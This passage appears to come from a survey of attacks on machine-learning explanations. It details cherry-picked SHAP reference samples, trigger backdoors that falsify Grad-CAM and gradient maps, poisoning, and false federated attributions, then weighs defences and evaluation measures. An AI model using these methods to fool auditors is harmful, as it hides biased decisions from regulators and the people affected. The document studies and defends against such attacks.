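Laberge and colleagues therefore use only real rows and choose which ones to hand over. Their audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor asks for the model's output for every person in the company's data, separated by a protected feature such as gender. These outputs reveal that one group does worse on average.
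2. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that happen to differ between the groups.
3. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. The people to explain come from the disadvantaged group and the reference rows from the other.
4. For reasons of privacy and computing time, the company supplies only a sample of rows from each group.

Using a small sample of reference rows is normal practice. Common explainers in the SHAP software draw 100 rows at random when a dataset has more than that. An auditor who runs the genuine software on the rows the company supplied reproduces the company's explanation exactly.

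Let $\Phi_s(z_j)$ be the average score of the protected feature $s$ when row $z_j$ is the only reference row. If the company draws row $j$ with probability $\omega_j$, the score in a large sample approaches

$$\Phi_s = \sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j) .$$

This is a simple weighted sum, and the company can compute every $\Phi_s(z_j)$ in advance. It then chooses the probabilities that minimise

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\,W(\omega),$$

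where $\beta$ is 1 or −1, the sign of the original score, so that the first term shrinks the score towards zero. The Wasserstein distance $W(\omega)$ measures how far the model's outputs on the reweighted rows are from its outputs on all the rows, as the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. A large $\lambda$ makes the sample harder to tell from a random one. The problem is equivalent to finding the cheapest flow through a network, for which fast exact algorithms exist.

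The model $x_1 x_2$ again shows why this can work. Let $x_1$ be the protected feature, let the person to explain be $(1, 1)$, and let half of the reference group be $(0, 0)$ and half $(0, 1)$. SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of ½ against a $(0, 0)$ row and 1 against a $(0, 1)$ row, so a random sample gives about ¾. If the company hands over only $(0, 0)$ rows, the score falls to ½. The model's output is 0 for both kinds of row, so $W(\omega)$ is zero and no test of the outputs can tell the biased sample from a random one, though checking the values of $x_2$ would reveal the bias.

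This attack also requires the protected feature to interact with other features. If the protected feature only added a fixed amount to the output, its score would be the same against every row of the reference group, so choosing among the rows could not change it.

### How much the scores fell

Laberge and colleagues give their auditor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions of outputs, and the Wald test, which compares averages. On honestly drawn samples, the combined procedure raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time, as intended.

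The company knows the auditor's procedure, so it runs the same tests in advance. For each of many values of $\lambda$, it draws 100 biased samples, tests them, and discards the value if the tests flag too many samples (more than 10% in the paper's example). From the remaining values, it picks the one that gives the protected feature the smallest score.

They ran 46 such attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with 200 rows in each sample:

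| Dataset | Records | Protected feature | Median reduction in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing | 41,175 | Age | About 90% |
| Adult | 48,842 | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Share of white residents | About 50% |

The most successful attack on the last two datasets reduced the score by about 90%. In one example from Adult, gender had the most negative score of any feature before the attack and ranked sixth after it. Choosing the most favourable of many random samples reduced the scores less in the same computing time.

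The auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud, largely because the experiment has the company discard any setting that the tests would often catch. The result shows that strongly misleading samples can pass these tests, but it provides little evidence about tests that the company did not foresee.

The tests are also weaker than they could be. The auditor compares the 200 supplied outputs with 200 drawn at random from the full list. At the procedure's significance level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm only if the share of outputs below some threshold differs by at least about 16 percentage points. Comparing the supplied outputs with the whole list, which the auditor already has, would lower this to roughly 11 points for a large dataset, but it still wouldn't check the input features.

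The company can't hide the gap between the groups, which remains visible in the outputs from the first step. SHAP's scores must also still add up to the gap in the sample, so shrinking gender's score means changing the scores of other features to compensate. In a preliminary extension, Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink the scores of gender, relationship and marital status together in the Adult data, because relationship and marital status can reveal gender. Two of the three scores shrank considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. The method applies only to the usual form of SHAP, which ignores how features occur together. Laberge and colleagues leave the conditional form to future work.

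### Corrupting the examples of a concept

Some explainers for images take a different kind of reference data, a small collection of pictures that illustrate a concept. To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst using TCAV supplies pictures of stripes and pictures without them. TCAV finds the direction that separates the two sets inside one layer of the network, then measures how much the score for "zebra" rises along that direction. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attack the example pictures and leave both the network and the zebra photographs alone. They change each pixel by at most 8/255, so that the layer represents the stripes much like unrelated images, or like another concept of the attacker's choice. For a set $P$ of examples of the target concept, the perturbation of picture $x$ at layer $\ell$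 is

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| f_\ell(x + \delta) - \mu_P \big\| ,$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the layer's activations and $\mu_P$ is their average over $P$.

The untargeted attack made "scaly" look much less important for recognising snakes, although the score hardly changed for one snake and one layer. The targeted attack made corgis, dumbbells and bubbles appear to matter for recognising honeycombs. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact network or explainer. Pictures prepared for one network also hid the role of stripes in two others with different designs, and the same attack corrupted the output of a second explainer, which draws an image of what a unit responds to. An analyst usually reuses one set of examples for many questions, so a few corrupted pictures can distort all the answers.

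### Letting the auditor choose the rows

All these attacks depend on the attacker controlling the reference data, so the most direct remedy is to use data from another source. An auditor who can collect records independently, from a public register or a survey of customers, can compute the plot or the SHAP scores from those instead. The attacks don't change the model, so genuine records will produce the unmanipulated explanation.

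If only the company has suitable records, the auditor can still choose among them. In the scenario of Laberge and colleagues, the company gives the auditor the model's output for each person before any explanations are computed. The auditor could pick outputs from this list at random and ask for the matching records, which would stop the company from choosing whose records to supply. The company could still falsify the features in those records, but each false record would have to produce the output already on the list.

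Random selection doesn't help if the company has prepared the columns to its advantage. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who groups a continuous feature, such as age, into ranges before the data reach the model, and looks for a grouping that lowers a protected feature's SHAP ranking. The auditor receives only the processed data, so they can't compare the result with other groupings. This attack isn't limited to the reference data, because the vendor also makes the decisions about the model. A sensible precaution is to ask for the raw records and the code that transforms them.

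If the auditor has to accept a prepared sample, tests should cover the inputs as well as the outputs. Comparing each column with an independent source would probably expose the altered blood pressures in the heart example, but it would miss a sample in which each column looks normal and the values occur in unusual combinations. An auditor could look for such combinations by training a classifier to tell the supplied rows from independent ones. With 200 rows and dozens of features, this test has limited power. A company that knew about it could also run it beforehand and adjust the sample to pass, though the sample would then have a smaller effect on the explanation.

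### Bounds on how far a curve can move

A test that finds only a small difference is more useful if the auditor knows how much damage a small difference can do. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove a limit for partial dependence. If the model's output never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, then

$$\big|PD_c(z; p) - PD_c(z; \tilde{p})\big| \le 2B\, d_{TV}(p, \tilde{p}),$$

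where $p$ and $\tilde{p}$ are the original and altered distributions of all the features except $c$. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

The bound holds because both curves average the same predictions with different weights, so their difference is at most $B$ times the total change in the weights, which is $2d_{TV}$. In the model $x_1 x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1, reducing the share of rows with $x_2 = 1$ from 75% to 25%, with $x_2 = -1$ in the rest, gives $d_{TV} = 0.5$. The curve at $z = 1$ then falls from 0.5 to −0.5, a change of 1, which equals the bound.

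For a model that returns probabilities, the paper sets $B = 1$, but subtracting ½ from every prediction gives a tighter bound. This lowers the largest absolute value to ½ without changing the difference between the curves, so the curve can move by at most $d_{TV}$. If the auditor knew that the distance was at most 0.05, an attack could not reverse a plot that rose by 30 percentage points, because each end could be off by at most 5 points.

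To find the distance, the auditor has to estimate the underlying distributions, because two finite samples with no row in common have a total variation distance of 1 even if neither has been manipulated. This estimation is difficult with many features, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that its own numerical estimates are prone to error.

Its experiments used pretrained neural networks on three datasets and compared random noise with a genetic attack. On a diabetes dataset, the attack could drastically change the curve at most of the points tested. On a simulated dataset it often had little effect, so the worst case allowed by the bound does not always occur.

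Conditional dependence averages predictions only over rows whose value of the feature is close to $z$, so it avoids the impossible cases that a dishonest model can exploit. In the experiments, however, it was on average less robust to altered data than ordinary partial dependence.

Accumulated local effects, a third kind of curve, add up small changes in the prediction among similar rows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues prove a bound for these as well:

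$$2L\,(z - z_{\min})\,\max_{u}\, d_{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid u),\, \tilde{p}(\cdot \mid u)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the maximum rate at which the model's output can change, $z_{\min}$ is the start of the curve, and $p(\cdot \mid u)$ is the distribution of the other features among rows where the explained feature equals $u$. The bound grows along the curve because errors accumulate. It gives no protection for decision trees, because their output jumps and so has no finite $L$. A project summary from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre, shows poisoned data changing accumulated local effects in a financial example, so switching to accumulated local effects plots does not solve the problem either.

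### Proving that the explanation is genuine

Cryptography can address a different weakness, the customer's inability to check how a company computed an explanation with a secret model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system for LIME that lets a bank prove it used the declared procedure without revealing the model's weights. It has two phases:

1. Before any customer arrives, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights but doesn't disclose them. The settings of the explainer are either public or part of the commitment.
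2. For each application, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer's computer checks the proof, which can succeed only if the bank followed the declared procedure with the committed weights, apart from a negligible chance of error.

LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, and a dishonest bank could keep drawing new copies until it liked the result. Yadav and colleagues prevent this by combining a random number that the bank has committed to with another that the customer sends with the application. The combined number determines the copies, so neither side can choose them. To save computation, the proof only verifies that the bank's solution for LIME's simple model is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating the fitting.

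For standard LIME with 300 copies on small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first finds the nearest input with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes. The networks had two layers with 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees, so the experiments don't show how long a proof would take or how big it would be for a large model.

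The proof shows that the bank computed the explanation correctly, but not that it chose the inputs honestly. Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank can still commit to a model trained to give harmless explanations for biased decisions. The protocol has no reference dataset, because its version of LIME draws the copies around the applicant. A proof for SHAP or partial dependence would have to cover the reference rows too, and a bank that had committed to a cherry-picked sample could still give a valid proof that it used that sample.

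A company could commit to its full dataset before the audit, then use a random number chosen jointly with the auditor to select the rows for the explanation. This would prevent the biased sampling that Laberge and colleagues used, but the auditor would still need outside evidence that the committed records describe real people.

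## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A company that supplies honest reference data and runs a genuine explainer can still get false explanations if someone tampered with the model's training. These explanations may mislead the developer as well as the auditor.

An attacker who controls the training loss as well as the training examples can manipulate explanations more directly than one who controls the examples alone. The examples are enough for an ordinary backdoor. The attacker adds pictures that contain a trigger and gives them a wrong label, and standard training teaches the network to associate the trigger with that label. But a normal dataset has no labels for explanations, and the standard loss depends on predictions and labels, not on the saliency map, so someone who supplies just the data can influence the map only indirectly. The best-known backdoor attacks on explanations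 avoid this difficulty by assuming that the attacker trains or edits the network. That assumption fits a supplier of pretrained networks or a training service, but not someone who posts poisoned pictures online for others to collect.

### Changing only the data

With data alone, the attacker faces a two-level optimisation. Let $D$ be the honest training data, $P$ the examples that the attacker adds, and $t$ the explanation that the attacker wants for an input $x$. The problem is

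$$\min_{P}\; \big\|g(f_{\theta^*}, x) - t\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_0(D \cup P;\, \theta).$$

The inner minimisation is the developer's ordinary training, which produces the weights $\theta^*$. To preserve the predictions, the attacker must also require the resulting model to agree on real cases with a model trained without poisoned data. The search takes a lot of computation because any change to $P$ changes the trained weights, and computing the exact change would require retraining the model.

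The earlier linear models, whose two features are equal in every real case, show why this kind of attack is possible. If the label is the features' common value, any model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ whose weights add up to 1 fits the real data. If the attacker adds one row with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and the label 0, the only model that fits all the data is $x_2$. If the added row's label is 10 instead, the only such model is $10x_1 - 9x_2$. Both models make the same predictions for real cases, but the single added row determines the explanation.

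Real features are rarely exactly equal, which makes the attack harder. Let the label be $x_1$ in $N$ real rows, and let $x_1 - x_2$ have a typical size of $s$ and be unrelated to $x_1 + x_2$. The attacker wants to shift the credit to $x_2$ and adds $m$ rows with $x_1 = ½$, $x_2 = -½$ and the label $-½$. Least-squares fitting without a constant term then gives

$$w_1 = \frac{N s^2}{N s^2 + m}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - w_1 .$$

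With 1,000 real rows and $s = 0.01$, one poisoned row lowers the weight of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.09. With $s = 0.1$, lowering it to 0.10 takes 90 poisoned rows, or about 8% of the enlarged dataset. The typical change in the prediction for a real row also grows, from about 0.009 to 0.09. Data poisoning therefore takes the fewest rows and changes predictions least when features nearly duplicate each other. In this example, a developer who checked for unusual combinations of values would have a good chance of finding the poisoned rows.

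A neural network is harder to manipulate, because it can fit a few stray examples without changing its gradient elsewhere. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes a first attack of this type, by Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), which surrounds a chosen input with poisoned examples. This can work because the labels on either side of an input affect the gradient there, even if the prediction stays the same. According to Noppel, the procedure is rather resource-intensive and changes the explanations of only a few inputs.

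Noppel also reports an attempt in a Master's thesis to plant a trigger for false explanations by changing only the training data. The attacker altered the images in each batch within a fixed limit and left the labels unchanged. The attacker tried to make the gradient of the ordinary loss on the altered batch point in the same direction as the gradient of a loss that includes the false explanations. A victim who trained on these images with the ordinary loss would then update the model roughly as if training with the attacker's loss.

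The method manipulated explanations in some settings, but it required altering 100% of the training data, with around 100 optimisation steps for each batch. Changing the graphics card model or the batch order prevented the attack. Data augmentation, such as the random cropping or flipping of images that developers often use during training, substantially weakened it. This fragility makes sense if each batch works only for the weights the network has when it reaches that batch. An outside supplier of data would rarely know the developer's hardware, batch order and random choices.

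These results are weak evidence that attackers can falsify explanations in practice by changing data alone. One attack affects only a few inputs, and the other needs the whole dataset and an unusually predictable victim. Noppel calls the subject largely unexplored.

Some developers make an attacker's task easier by training on explanations as well as labels. They might mark the object in each picture and penalise the network when its saliency map highlights the background. Noppel points out that an attacker could then poison the annotations. The attacker would not need to control the loss, because the developer's own loss already pulls the maps towards the annotations. Noppel also warns that unpoisoned annotations could have a similar effect by accident, with the network learning to produce a sensible map while still relying on the background.

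### Training a trigger into the network

An attacker who controls training can specify the explanation directly and make it depend on a trigger. Viering and colleagues added branches to the network so that a trigger would produce false Grad-CAM maps.

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, kept the structure and changed the loss. They start from a normally trained network $f$ and fine-tune it into $\tilde{f}$ on a mixture of clean images $x$ and copies $\tilde{x}$ with the trigger. Apart from a constant factor, their loss is

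$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \,\|g(\tilde{f}, x) - g(f, x)\|^2 & \text{for a clean image,} \\ \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_2 \,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} & \text{for an image with the trigger.} \end{cases}$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ uses the correct label for both clean images and images with the trigger. A second term keeps the maps for clean images as they were before the attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ replaces that term for images with the trigger. The targeted version uses a bright frame as its target, much like Heo and colleagues' location objective, and the untargeted version resembles their top-k objective.

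The triggers look like everyday image effects. For a collection of bird photographs with 200 species, Fang and Choromanska used a popular photo filter called "nashville". For chest X-rays, they used a moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. They attacked the gradient, Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp, an explainer that works without gradients by carrying activations from the last convolutional layer back to the image. The two bird networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, originally classified 80.6% and 81.7% of clean images correctly. These are the results for separate attacks on each explainer:

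| Explainer | Version | Falsified maps with the trigger: VGG19 / ResNet50 / X-ray network | Change in accuracy on clean birds (points): VGG19 / ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Targeted | 99.5% / 99.8% / 83.7% | −0.7 / +0.6 |
| Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 98.1% / 99.7% / 88.0% | −1.4 / +0.4 |
| Gradient | Targeted | 79.1% / 43.5% / 75.0% | −7.3 / −4.0 |
| Gradient | Untargeted | 59.6% / 47.1% / 63.1% | −4.2 / −4.6 |
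| VisualBackProp | Targeted | 99.7% / 99.9% / 94.0% | −6.2 / −0.3 |
| VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 96.4% / 77.3% / 99.2% | −2.6 / −0.1 |

On clean images, at least 90% of the maps stayed correct in every case. The X-ray network's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a disease above those without, fell only slightly, from 0.837 to no lower than 0.822.

Attacks on the gradient were the least successful and among the most damaging to accuracy, while Grad-CAM was easy to falsify with almost no loss of accuracy. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because Fang and Choromanska set a separate success threshold for each combination of network, explainer and version.

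The photo filter makes birds harder to recognise even without an attack, lowering the original VGG19's accuracy from 80.6% to 76.1%. The attacked versions scored between 67.7% and 74.5% on filtered images, so the attack only roughly preserves accuracy.

One network can also be made to produce false explanations for several explainers at once. Fang and Choromanska summed the explanation losses for three explainers and report successful attacks, with accuracy similar to that of attacks on each explainer separately.

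The same method works on tabular data. For a small network that predicts credit card defaults, the gradient normally ranks credit balance and payment history as the most important features, but it ranks sex first when a customer's education and marital status are both "unknown". Anyone who fills in the form can supply that trigger.

Fang and Choromanska also reverse the backdoor, so that the explanation map is false unless the trigger is present. They propose this as a security feature, with the trigger as a key that gives selected users correct explanations. A dishonest developer could also use it to see correct maps while everyone else sees false ones. But a reversed backdoor is easier to expose, because the false maps appear on ordinary images.

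### A small patch that selects the explanation

Noppel and two colleagues developed a similar attack in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*. They also assume the attacker fully controls training, and they require the manipulated network to have the architecture the victim expects. When the trigger appears, one of their three variants keeps the prediction and falsifies only the explanation. The other two change the prediction; one also gives a misleading explanation, and the other keeps the original explanation to hide the attack.

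The attackers tested their method on a ResNet20 that classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square with a black border, which covers 1.6% of the image, and the target explanation was also a square. As in attacks on the input, the kinks of ReLU units interfere with the fine-tuning, because images with the trigger need a different gradient map from the normal one. The attackers therefore fine-tuned the network with softplus units, then restored the ReLU units.

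One way they compared maps was by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. Converted to that scale, the results in Noppel's dissertation for networks fine-tuned with this measure are:

| Explainer | Accuracy on clean images | Similarity to the original map, clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | Similarity to the target, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.8% | 0.50 | 87.0% | 0.83 |
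| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 0.87 | 88.4% | 0.89 |
| Relevance-CAM | 91.0% | 0.79 | 89.0% | 0.93 |

Relevance-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights the activations by LRP-style relevance scores. For both explainers, the maps of clean images stayed close to the originals and the trigger produced a clear square. The gradient maps of clean images changed much more. An auditor who had the original network could notice this, but a customer who has only seen the manipulated one has nothing to compare it with.

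The predictions also changed for some images. When the attackers fine-tuned with the mean squared error between maps instead, accuracy under the gradient attack fell from 91.7% on clean images to 81.6% with the trigger, so the trigger must have changed the prediction for at least one image in ten. The trigger hides a few pixels, which could account for part of the drop, but the attack still doesn't strictly preserve predictions.

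A network can hold several triggers. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes one in which a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross each produce an explanation in its own shape. In attacks on Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the maps had a structural similarity of 0.70 to 0.92 to their targets. In attacks on the gradient, fine-tuning with structural similarity produced maps with a similarity of about zero to all four targets. Fine-tuning with the mean squared error brought the gradient maps closer to the intended shapes, but accuracy on inputs with a trigger was only about 85% to 86%.

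An attacker could use such a collection of triggers to choose the explanation for each input. The attacker still has to get the trigger into the input. Noppel suggests this could be done with stickers on real objects, a compromised step in the software that prepares the images, or tampered hardware such as a camera.

### Why ordinary inputs do not reveal a trigger

The loss trains the network to give normal explanation maps on clean images, so checking more clean images mainly confirms that this part of the training worked. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the auditor never activates the false behaviour. Random search has almost no chance of finding the trigger, even though the network may also react to similar patterns. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about $4 \times 10^{115}$ patterns, without counting the possible positions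 of the patch.

However, an auditor could come across a common trigger such as a moiré pattern by accident. They might well attribute the resulting strange explanation map to the photograph's poor quality.

Methods for finding ordinary backdoors look mostly for their effect on predictions. Fang and Choromanska tried four defences:

- **Neural Cleanse** gives a network an anomaly score, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. It detected none of the networks that falsify all three explainers, because their triggers cause no large drop in accuracy.
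- **Activation clustering** checks whether clean and poisoned images form separate groups in the network's last hidden layer. In most cases the groups were hard to separate. The method also assumes that the defender has the poisoned training data, which a customer who downloads a finished network usually doesn't.
- **Fine-pruning** removes the units with the smallest activations, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. The targeted attacks generally survived until the pruning also damaged accuracy, and pruning sometimes made the untargeted attacks more successful.
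- **Denoising** smooths each image before the network sees it. It didn't remove the photo filter from the bird pictures, but it disrupted the moiré pattern on the X-rays.

Fang and Choromanska conclude that none of the defences is effective. This is too strong for denoising, which greatly reduced the targeted attacks on X-rays:

| Explainer | Targeted: before / after denoising | Untargeted: before / after denoising |
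|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 83.7% / 17.5% | 88.0% / 53.8% |
| Gradient | 75.0% / 19.6% | 63.1% / 27.1% |
| VisualBackProp | 94.0% / 15.7% | 99.2% / 73.7% |

Smoothing lowered the AUROC on clean images by 0.013 to 0.026. A hospital worried about this particular trigger may find that acceptable, but one that doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether smoothing will remove it. The untargeted attacks also still worked often enough to be a problem.

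The defences SentiNet and Februus find triggers by searching saliency maps for suspicious regions, since a trigger that changes a prediction often stands out there. Noppel reports bypassing both with networks trained to produce harmless-looking saliency maps. A backdoor that preserves predictions leaves even less for these tools to detect, because there is no wrong prediction to investigate.

A customer can also alter the network after receiving it. Noppel mentions a defence by Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag in which the customer changes the model's architecture by replacing parts of it. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger but has to be free to modify the network, and a regulator auditing someone else's model normally isn't.

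### False reports in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals or phones, train one model together. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the raw data, so it can't check it for poisoned examples.

Some systems combine the participants' explanations as well. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, propose one called xFedAlign:

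1. Each participant fits a small model that imitates the shared one and calculates an average attribution for each class.
2. The participant keeps only the highest-scoring features, which for the handwritten digits of MNIST means 128 of the 784 pixels, and sends their scores to the server with some added noise.
3. The server takes the median score for each pixel and returns the result as a common explanation.
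4. A penalty pulls the explanations of each participant's small model towards the common one.

The penalty doesn't act on the shared model's weights. A participant who sends false scores can therefore distort the common explanation without changing any predictions.

Wasif and colleagues tested this on MNIST with eight participants. The malicious ones reported scores that exaggerated a fixed group of pixels, whatever their data contained. One measure of damage is the share of the top 128 pixels that changed. The other is the increase in explanation drift, the average distance between the participants' explanations and the common one, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The table compares xFedAlign with a system that simply averages the reported explanations:

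| Malicious participants | Top pixels changed: averaging / xFedAlign | Increase in drift: averaging / xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% / 0% | 0.0010 / 0.0000 |
| 20% | 38.3% / 1.6% | 0.0039 / 0.0016 |
| 30% | 38.3% / 21.1% | 0.0074 / 0.0049 |
| 40% | 38.3% / 38.3% | 0.0113 / 0.0087 |

The median gives strong protection when 20% of participants are attackers, some at 30%, and none at 40% as measured by the top pixels. As long as attackers are a minority, the median for each pixel stays within the range of the honest reports. Pixels with similar scores can still swap ranks within that range, which may explain why the ranking changed so much. The percentages must be approximate, since none corresponds to a whole number out of eight participants.

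The paper's main results overstate how robust xFedAlign is against a large group of attackers. In those results, when the data is divided evenly among the participants, 12% of the top pixels change under xFedAlign, compared with 23% under averaging. These figures match the mean over all the attacker shares in the table plus the case with no attackers.

Drift would be a poor way to detect this attack. When participants hold different mixtures of digits, xFedAlign has a drift of 0.076 without any attackers, almost nine times the increase caused by making 40% of participants malicious. Whoever runs the server could easily attribute a slightly higher value to ordinary differences in the data.

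Wasif and colleagues require the attackers to keep any loss of accuracy below a set limit. But their measures of the attack's success cover only the explanations, not how much accuracy the attacked systems lost. Without attackers, xFedAlign was as accurate as standard federated learning on MNIST, at 98.6% with evenly divided data and 93.0% with unevenly divided data.

The threat model also allows malicious participants to alter their local training examples. But the attack Wasif and colleagues describe for their experiments falsifies the reported scores directly, which is much easier than finding training data that would produce them. The attack shows that a server shouldn't trust explanations it can't check, but it adds little evidence that poisoned examples alone can change a model's explanations.

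## How the attacks are evaluated

An attack on an explanation must change the explanation, leave the prediction the same, be hard to notice, and mislead someone who relies on the explanation. Researchers measure each of these conditions in several ways, and an attack can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

### How far the explanation moved

Suppose an explainer gives five features the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), and an attack changes them to (0.15, 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.05). The first feature has exchanged scores with the third, and the second with the fourth. These are the usual measures of such a change:

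| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that stay in the top $k$ | 0 for $k=2$, 0.67 for $k=3$, 1 for $k=4$ |
| Spearman correlation | $1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the change in rank of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features | 0.20 |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the old and new scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | −0.21 |
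| Mean squared error | Average squared difference between the old and new scores | 0.041 |

Four features move by two ranks and the fifth stays last, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 96/120 = 0.20$. It remains positive because of the fifth feature. The Pearson correlation gives that feature less weight because it uses the scores instead of the ranks. In a saliency map with 50,000 pixels, most scores may be close to zero, and the order of those pixels, which viewers ignore, can then dominate the Spearman correlation.

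Top-$k$ overlap depends heavily on $k$, so researchers should choose $k$ in advance to match the number of features a reader will look at. The overlap expected by chance also depends on how many features are ranked. Two random rankings share on average 40% of their top two when there are five features, but only 2% of their top 1,000 when the features are the pixels in a 224 by 224 map.

The right measure depends on the claim. To show that a bank has hidden the role of gender, researchers need to report gender's rank and score. Top-k overlap suits the claim that the leading features have changed, and a correlation suits the claim that the explanation as a whole is unstable. For a targeted attack, researchers mainly need to measure how closely the new explanation matches the target.

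For saliency maps, researchers often use the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two maps $u$ and $v$ in small windows and averages

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + c_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. SSIM suits the claim that two maps look alike, but it still compares each position in one map with the same position in the other, so a slight shift of a fine pattern can lower it sharply.

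In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues propose a measure of spatial agreement meant to allow for such shifts. They average each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square, scale each map to add up to one, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps from 1. If all the attribution is on one pixel and an attack moves it sideways, the agreement is 0.67 for a move of one pixel, 0.33 for two and 0 for three. A doctor would probably regard two spots three pixels apart as the same place, so the measure allows for less movement than its purpose suggests.

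Researchers also need to normalise explanations before comparing them. Doubling all five original scores gives a mean squared error of 0.057, more than the attack's 0.041, although each feature's share of the total stays the same. Noppel notes that researchers usually rescale explanations so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and that display software often does this automatically. Some forms of normalisation discard important information. If researchers take absolute values first, a feature that used to count against an applicant and now counts in their favour can appear unchanged.

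A success rate is the share of attacked cases that meet a set of conditions, and it can mislead if those conditions leave something out. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, counted one type of attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the new explanation was close enough to the target. In the successful case they illustrate, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.975, so the explanation had hardly changed, presumably because it already resembled the target.

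An attack should also change the explanation more than random noise of the same size does. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, noise alone displaced most of the top pixels, so a low overlap after an attack means little without that comparison. Explainers such as LIME and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so attacks on them should also be compared with the difference between two runs on the same unaltered input.

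### Whether the predictions survived

Researchers can check predictions by comparing totals or by comparing individual cases, and the two checks can give opposite answers. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, describe an attack on SHAP that leaves the model alone and reassigns its outputs to different people:

1. The attacker collects the model's score for each person and sorts the list from highest to lowest.
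2. Going down the list, the attacker looks for a member of one group directly above a member of the other, and exchanges the two people with a set probability. The scores stay where they are.
3. After several passes, each person receives the score at their new position.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores above 0.50, and two men score 0.80 and 0.55 while two women score 0.45 and 0.20. Both men get a loan and neither woman does. If the second man and the first woman swap scores, one man and one woman get a loan. The list of scores, its average and the number of approvals stay the same, but two of the four decisions change.

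Khan and Khan predicted diabetes in a dataset of 520 patients, with gender as the protected feature. In one test with logistic regression, the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions fell from 0.47 to 0.04. The exchanges keep the total number of favourable predictions fixed, so if the groups are equally large, closing the gap that much means changing the predictions for at least 21% of patients. Khan and Khan do not report how many predictions changed.

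SHAP's score for gender was effectively zero after the attack. But if patients receive the reassigned predictions, the actual gap between the groups has also shrunk. If only the auditor sees them, the false records are enough to explain the deception, without any property of SHAP. Submitting one person alone would expose the attack, because there would be nobody to swap predictions with and the original prediction would be returned.

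Khan and Khan also claim that the attack pushes fairness measures towards their ideal values, but their results only partly support this. In the diabetes test above, a measure based on the groups' true and false positive rates moved from 0.03 to −0.23, where 0 is ideal. For a neural network on German Credit, the gap in favourable predictions grew in five of six settings, from −0.06 to as much as −0.14. The attack always moves the same group down the list, which probably increases the disparity when that group is already behind.

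Even when an input keeps the same predicted class, the model's output may have changed enough to justify a new explanation. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that current notions of robustness largely ignore these changes. If a classifier becomes much less confident that a picture shows a dog, an explanation map that shifts away from the dog may be accurate. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and use a neural network to generate inputs that meet it, so that a poor score reflects a weakness in the explainer rather than the model.

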